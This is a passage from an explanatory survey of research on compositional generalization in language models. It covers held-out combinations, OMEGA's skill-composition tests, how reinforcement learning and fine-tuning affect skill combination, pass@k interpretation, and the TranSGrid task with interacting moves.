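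Other tests used an operation that was absent from the training data. Accuracy was 0%, but no learner could have known what the operation did, so these results are not evidence about reasoning. Changing the string length is a fairer test. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right, and tended to add or drop letters to make the length four.

Models could usually handle a missing operation or combination after fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples were of the unseen kind. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that models depend on familiar patterns. For the missing pair, it also fits the idea that the training data lacked the few examples needed to rule out the shortcut.

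Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiments. The first theorem bounds the test loss by the training loss plus a term for how much the two distributions differ. For a held-out combination, that difference is at its maximum and the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss, so it doesn't show whether a model will fail. A second theorem, that accuracy falls exponentially with novelty, assumes that each new element multiplies the success rate by a factor below one.

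### Replies to the study

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The current version of the study includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, as well as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on the same kind of problem. On a combination left out of training, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step problems alone, both scored 0% on one-step problems and under 0.3% on three-step problems.

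Size alone therefore doesn't prevent the failure. But these larger models had just trained on a very narrow set of problems, so their scores reflect the effects of that training more than their earlier abilities. Before it, they might well have managed to shift the letters of a string twice if asked in ordinary words.

Goedecke's second objection is that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, not reasoning. He thinks reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course, which is why reasoning models so often write "wait". This is a good criticism of the study's title, but it doesn't explain why the models failed on a combination missing from their training data. Applying known operations in a new order is easier than choosing an approach, and a model that had learned the two operations separately would have combined them correctly.

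He also points out that Zhao and colleagues compare the models with an ideal reasoner, not with people, who often do badly outside their own field. Without a human comparison, the study can't show that the models' dependence on familiar problems is unusual. The missing-pair test would be easy to give to people, though most would probably solve it.

### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement disappears once each result is matched to what was new in the test:

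| Test, with written steps | Shown in training | New in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-Task | all five operations alone, four of them in chains | the fifth operation in a chain; up to nine steps | 67–87% at nine steps |
| "Mirage", missing pair | three of the four orders of two operations | the fourth order | 0.01% |
| "Mirage", unseen operation | one operation | a different operation | 0% |
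| "Mirage", unseen number of steps (Llama and Qwen) | two steps only | one or three steps | 0–0.3% |

Atom-Task uses only known operations, so the third row doesn't contradict it. The results on length differ because Atom-Task's training chains have one, three or five steps, which shows that the number of steps can vary, while a model that sees only two-step problems can learn to always write two steps. Models can also succeed on chains longer than those they trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps solved all the longer ones.

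The two studies' results are in real tension only on the missing pair. Both test known operations in a new combination with written steps, but the Atom-Task model mostly succeeds while the "mirage" models almost always fail. The shortcut is probably the best explanation. The "mirage" training has only two operations and leaves out one pair, so the first operation sometimes determines the second. In Atom-Task's training chains, several different operations can follow any operation, so a model has to read the list. Most of Atom-Task's training examples also show a single operation by itself, which the "mirage" training in the table never does.

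Pretraining is a less likely explanation, because Qwen3-14B failed on the missing pair even though it is larger than the Qwen model that succeeded on Atom-Task. Liang and colleagues' bound doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the model does well on each step's input. In the "mirage" test, the intermediate string and the next operation were both familiar, but the full input, which still included the original instruction, was not. Whether the step counts as in-distribution depends on how much of that input the model uses.

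An evaluator could test the explanation by adding single-operation examples to the "mirage" training set, and separately by adding more operations while leaving out one pair. If either change let the model solve the missing pair, the original failure would be due to the training data and not to a general limit on chain of thought.

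## Skills trained apart and tested together

The operations in Atom-Task are small, and every problem lists them in the order the model should apply them. Other splits use whole skills as features, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and factorising a polynomial. The model is trained on each skill separately and then tested on problems that need both. These problems don't name the skills, so the model also has to work out how to combine them.

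### OMEGA's matched problem sets

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic puzzles. Each generator produces problems that call for one strategy, at several levels of difficulty, and a program computes the answers. Each training set comes with an in-distribution test and one of three out-of-distribution tests:

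- Exploratory tests have harder problems from the same generator, much like a productivity test.
- Compositional tests have problems that need two skills which the training set covers only separately.
- Transformative tests have problems that look like the training problems, but the practised method fails on them or takes far too long.

The compositional splits follow three design rules. A test problem must require the model to integrate the two skills rather than apply one after the other. The training set must include problems for each skill. Those problems must be hard enough that the model has something to learn.

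In one of the seven compositional splits, the model trains on common factors of integers, such as 21385 and 2961, and on real roots of cubic polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which factorise as follows:

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found the real roots of both polynomials, as in training, and looked for a shared root would therefore find none. It could instead apply Euclid's method for integers, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder, to the polynomials, but neither kind of training problem requires this.

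OMEGA's training data cover both skills but not how to combine them. Fu and Liu's definition of a held-out combination, by contrast, requires the training data to cover both the parts and the way to combine them, and the quantifier grid's training data included other pairings of the same features. A model that fails OMEGA's compositional tests may lack a step it could only have learned in pretraining.

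### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels, 500 for each skill. The table shows the two compositional splits with the largest gains and, for the first split, scores for the separate skills.

| Test | Skills needed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the pieces of a polygon after rotating its diagonals | first skill only | 13% | about 82% |
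| Find how often a letter pattern occurs in random words | second skill only | 6% | 22% |
| Count the rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon | both | 5% | 20% |
| Solve a matrix problem that involves counting arrangements | matrix rank and permutations | 30% | 38% |

Most other splits showed small gains on the combined problems, and the split with polynomial divisors showed none. Sun and colleagues conclude that models still fail to integrate two skills they have mastered separately.

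That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The model had not mastered letter patterns, since it still got 78% of those problems wrong. Each compositional test also has only 20 to 50 problems, so the rise from 30% to 38% is only two to four problems. There is better evidence that the original gains, though small, probably depended on the relevant skills. After the model trained on linear equations and integer divisors, which have little to do with either test, its accuracy fell from 5% to 2% on the rectangles and from 30% to 12% on the matrix problems.

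The model improved much more on harder problems that needed a familiar method. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, it gained 61 points at the training levels and 53 points one level up. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the training levels and 8 points one level up. Its accuracy stayed near zero on most transformative tests, and on one test training lowered it from 70% to 40%. The model had practised finding the rank of a matrix by elimination, and that test used large patterned matrices whose rank follows from the pattern.

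### Newer models on these problems

OMEGA compared leading models in mid-2025. On the compositional problems, o3-mini and o4-mini did best, particularly on matrix rank and polynomials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had more moderate scores. All four models are now old. Sun and colleagues set the required knowledge at about the level of the AIME, a US school competition, and the best models of late 2026 can do far harder mathematics.

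A high score on OMEGA from a current model would still be weak evidence of how it learned to combine the skills. Two of the benchmark's published compositional examples, about colouring an octagon and placing chips in a grid, are questions from the 2024 AIME, so newer models have probably been trained on them and their solutions. OMEGA can still measure the effect of training on the separate skills.

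Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab wrote in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026) that models can solve superhuman tasks but remain unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Some of the studies they cite for this are from 2022 and 2023, so the claim may not fully describe the newest models.

### New combinations or stronger old ones

OMEGA's results bear on a wider debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills. Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, argue that it mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that it can teach models to compose old skills into new ones, and they trained models on nested string functions to show this.

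Researchers often try to settle the question with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If the original model catches up with the trained one as *k* grows, it could already produce the correct answers. If a gap remains, the training may have added a new ability.

However, a gap that remains at pass@512 doesn't prove that reinforcement learning taught the model a new approach. An approach that the original model takes once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only 5% of sets of 512 samples. Reinforcement learning could make that approach common, and it would then look new under pass@512. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of success is useless in practice, so the two sides partly disagree about when a rare behaviour counts as an ability.

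### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, defined two skills, recalling facts learned in training and reading facts that appear only in the prompt. To control which facts each skill needed, they invented biographies linked by 39 relations, such as "spouse" and "business partner". A combined question needs both skills. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor, the model may have to read who the editor is and remember who her partner is.

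The combined questions have three levels of novelty:

- In the first, the sequence of relations occurred in training, but with other people.
- In the second, every relation occurred in training, but not in this sequence. A model trained on "business partner → occupation" and "business partner → spouse" might get "spouse → occupation".
- In the third, at least one relation never occurred in any training question, though the model has the facts it needs.

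Only the second level tests held-out combinations as defined earlier. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on combined questions. The two rows with reinforcement learning show means over three runs.

| Training | Seen sequence | New sequence | Unseen relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Fine-tuning on all combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
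| Fine-tuning on combined questions, then reinforcement learning on others | 80.3% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuning on separate skills, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 83.1% | 66.3% | 48.8% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new ways of combining skills, but only if the model has first learned the separate skills. Their recipe, which teaches those skills first, is clearly better for unseen relations. For new sequences, it does about as well as starting with combined questions, though starting with combined questions was better by 13 points when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B. The advantage of teaching the skills separately is therefore on unseen relations, which a held-out-combination test doesn't measure.

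The pass@*k* results also support their view. Reinforcement learning left a gap that remained at 512 samples for the model that began with separate skills, but had nearly closed by 32 for the model that began with combined questions. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the first model's persistent errors came from facts in the prompt, usually early in the chain. Afterwards, 70% came from facts it had to recall, usually near the end. The model had evidently become much better at connecting the two sources.

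But another of their results fits the opposing view. After fine-tuning on the separate skills, the model improved markedly when trained on only 50 questions that combined them, through either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Since so few examples were enough, the model was probably already close to being able to combine the skills.

### Nested string functions

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built problems from 24 functions that transform strings and ten patterns for passing results between them. A problem might apply one function to the outputs of two others. They fine-tuned a model on written solutions to problems three functions deep, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and tested it on combinations that appeared in neither stage.

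On unseen combinations four functions deep, the fine-tuned model got 4.8% right. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and the same number of steps on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. The test changes depth and combination together, but a separate test kept the depth at three:

| Functions covered by fine-tuning | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations before reinforcement learning | Unseen combinations after |
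|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 98% | 22% | 55% |
| 20 of 24 | 96% | 15% | 36% |

The scores on seen combinations were measured after reinforcement learning, which used all 24 functions in both cases. An evaluator who looked only at these scores would hardly notice that fine-tuning had left out four functions.

Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning stage. Putting them back as single-function problems barely improved accuracy on deeper combinations, but including them in combinations largely restored it.

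Reinforcement learning worked best when it used none of the combinations from fine-tuning. Kong and colleagues attribute this to exploration beyond the fine-tuning examples. But separate sets can also give the model more distinct combinations in total, which may explain some of the benefit.

### One operation or a series of them

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice on data structures, such as arrays and search trees. A single-operation problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

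Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on one of two kinds of problem, at lengths of 5 to 10, and tested at lengths of up to 30. The three kinds of combination were repeating one operation, alternating insertions with deletions, and building a tree whose branches the model has to compute separately and then merge.

Training on single operations helped a little with repeated insertions and hardly at all with alternating operations or branching trees. Training on combined problems helped with all three and also kept or improved accuracy on single operations. The results for alternating operations were similar with OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods used the same number of training steps, so the combined problems provided more practice per step. The extra practice can't explain the result for branching trees, because the original model was already almost perfect on the single operations in that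 task.

He and colleagues prove a bound that, like Liang and colleagues' bound for Atom-Task, depends on how well the training problems match the steps of a chain. Let ε be the error rate on single-operation problems. Then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong final answer}] \le C\varepsilon, \qquad C=\max_c \frac{\text{expected occurrences of } c \text{ per chain}}{\text{share of } c \text{ in single-operation training}}$$

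where *c* is a situation the model can face at one step, including the operation and its input. Suppose that every chain contains one deletion from a nearly full table, but only 1 in 200 training problems does. A model that always gets this step wrong has an error rate of just 0.5% on the training problems, yet it fails every chain. *C* is then at least 200, so the bound allows for this.

Transfer from chains of operations to single operations is easier. If a wrong first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that solves most chains must get most first steps right, and each first step is a single operation.

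A pilot test on software tool calls showed the same pattern. Training on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several calls worked for both.

### Where the studies agree

Two of the studies give figures for reinforcement learning on both kinds of problem:

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning on separate skills | After reinforcement learning on combined problems |
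|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, new sequences | 28.2% | 28.3% | 60.9% |
| Kong and colleagues, four functions deep | 4.8% | 14.8% | 42.6% |

The starting models in the first row differ slightly. For the run on separate skills, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 80% of the separate-skill data and kept the rest for reinforcement learning. The 28.2% figure is for a model fine-tuned on all of that data. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 points between the two kinds of practice.

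The data-structure results and OMEGA also suggest that practising skills separately isn't enough. A model needs practice in combining them too, and it can then handle combinations that it hasn't practised. This makes OMEGA's low scores less surprising, because its training sets contain no combined problems.

The model also needs each skill before reinforcement learning begins. In the biography study, models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less on the combined questions. The string experiment had a similar result when fine-tuning omitted four functions. Both results fit the formula of Ni and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning achieves little if correct answers are too rare at the start.

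The studies differ on what fine-tuning should teach first. Cheng and colleagues recommend separate skills, while Kong and colleagues found that training on written solutions to combined problems worked better than training on single functions, even when the later tests used single functions. These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because the "separate skills" in the biography study are already chains of two to five facts, all from memory or all from the prompt. A model trained on these chains only has to learn to switch between sources, while a model trained on single string functions has seen no chaining.

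It is less clear whether reinforcement learning is necessary. In the data-structure study, fine-tuning on worked solutions did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer problems, where reinforcement learning held up better. But when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of separate and combined questions, it reached 62.9% on new sequences and 43.3% on unseen relations without reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning run in the table reached 60.9% and 50.9% with far fewer combined questions, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with equal data.

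*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on Skill-Mix texts by GPT-4 that combined two or three skills. The models became better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning data. They probably knew most of these skills from pretraining, so the examples mainly had to teach them to fit several into one short text. In the later studies, models also generalised after practice on smaller or different combinations.

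Another approach avoids giving the model the new combination. Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model together with a harness, the software through which a model acts. The model writes code that divides a long text and passes the pieces to new calls to a model, so each call gets a familiar kind of problem. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, the system did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model without the harness improved less. Testing such a system measures the model and the harness together, so an evaluator can't credit the result to the model alone.

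### When the parts change each other's effects

In many of the splits described so far, the parts barely affect one another. For example, the output for SCAN's "jump left and walk twice" is the output for "jump left" followed by the output for "walk twice". *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces TranSGrid, a task that tests models on parts that do interact.

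The model receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to write a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Each of the 86 possible moves shifts a row or column, swaps it with its neighbour, or rotates a 2 × 2 block. Any series that produces the target board counts as correct.

Moves interact because they affect overlapping cells. For example, a solver might rotate a block clockwise, rotate the overlapping block to its right clockwise, and then rotate the first block back. The three moves touch six cells but leave two of them unchanged, so the first and last moves are hard to detect from the final board. Qi and colleagues chose 12 patterns like this, each with three to five moves, and built test problems containing up to three of these patterns.

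They trained seven transformers from scratch, with 1 to 88 million parameters, on 30 million problems that took one to nine moves. The tests have problems of up to 12 moves. The table shows results for the largest model:

| Test | One answer | Any of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, 1–12 moves | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, 1–12 moves | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, 1–4 moves | 95.9% | 98.4% |
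| TranSGrid, 5–8 moves | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| TranSGrid, 9–12 moves | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Interactions limited | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| All but the last move given | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The 15.8% result on the hardest problems partly reflects their length, since about three-quarters of them are longer than any problem in training. The 54.3% result on problems with five to eight moves is better evidence about combining skills, because the model had trained on all of those lengths. Qi and colleagues also compared results on the standard test and TranSGrid at each length and found a substantial gap within the training range.

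To limit interactions between moves, they made the moves act on separate parts of the board in all problems of up to nine moves. The gap almost disappeared, even though the number of moves stayed the same. This is good evidence that the interactions caused most of the difficulty.

The other variation gave the model every move except the last, which made the task more like SCAN, where the input specifies what to do. Qi and colleagues report that this also brought accuracy back to roughly the standard level, but that is true only when the model gets eight answers and one correct answer is enough. With one answer, it still scored 14 points lower than on the standard test, even though it had just one move to find. It may have had trouble following a series of moves that it wouldn't have generated itself.

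The results show that interacting moves are hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from novelty. If the training moves were random, a particular three-move pattern at a particular place on the board would occur about 150 times in 30 million problems, while a particular five-move pattern would usually not occur at all. Some of the 12 patterns could therefore be much newer to the model than others. Training a comparison model on many problems with these patterns would help separate the effect of novelty from the difficulty of the patterns themselves.

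The task also requires search, so a model could know exactly what every move does and still fail to find the right eight moves among 86<sup>8</sup> possible sequences. A model that can write out and check its attempts might do much better, but all seven models were small and had to write the moves directly.

A high score on a split whose parts don't interact shows that the model can handle each part in a new setting and combine the results, but the model may still be unable to predict what happens when one part changes or hides the effect of another. The quantifier grid requires a little more than SCAN's simplest combinations, because "no" reverses the effect of deleting an adjective, but the model has only two directions to learn.

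A low score is easier to interpret when the parts don't interact, because the model has failed at the simpler task. When they do interact, the evaluator also has to check that the training data determine their joint effect. Moves on a board have fixed effects, so anyone who knows them can work out the result of any series, but OMEGA's training problems don't establish how two mathematical skills fit together. The approach Qi and colleagues took with limited interactions suggests a useful control for other datasets, which would use two tests built from the same parts with the same number of steps and let the parts interact in only one.
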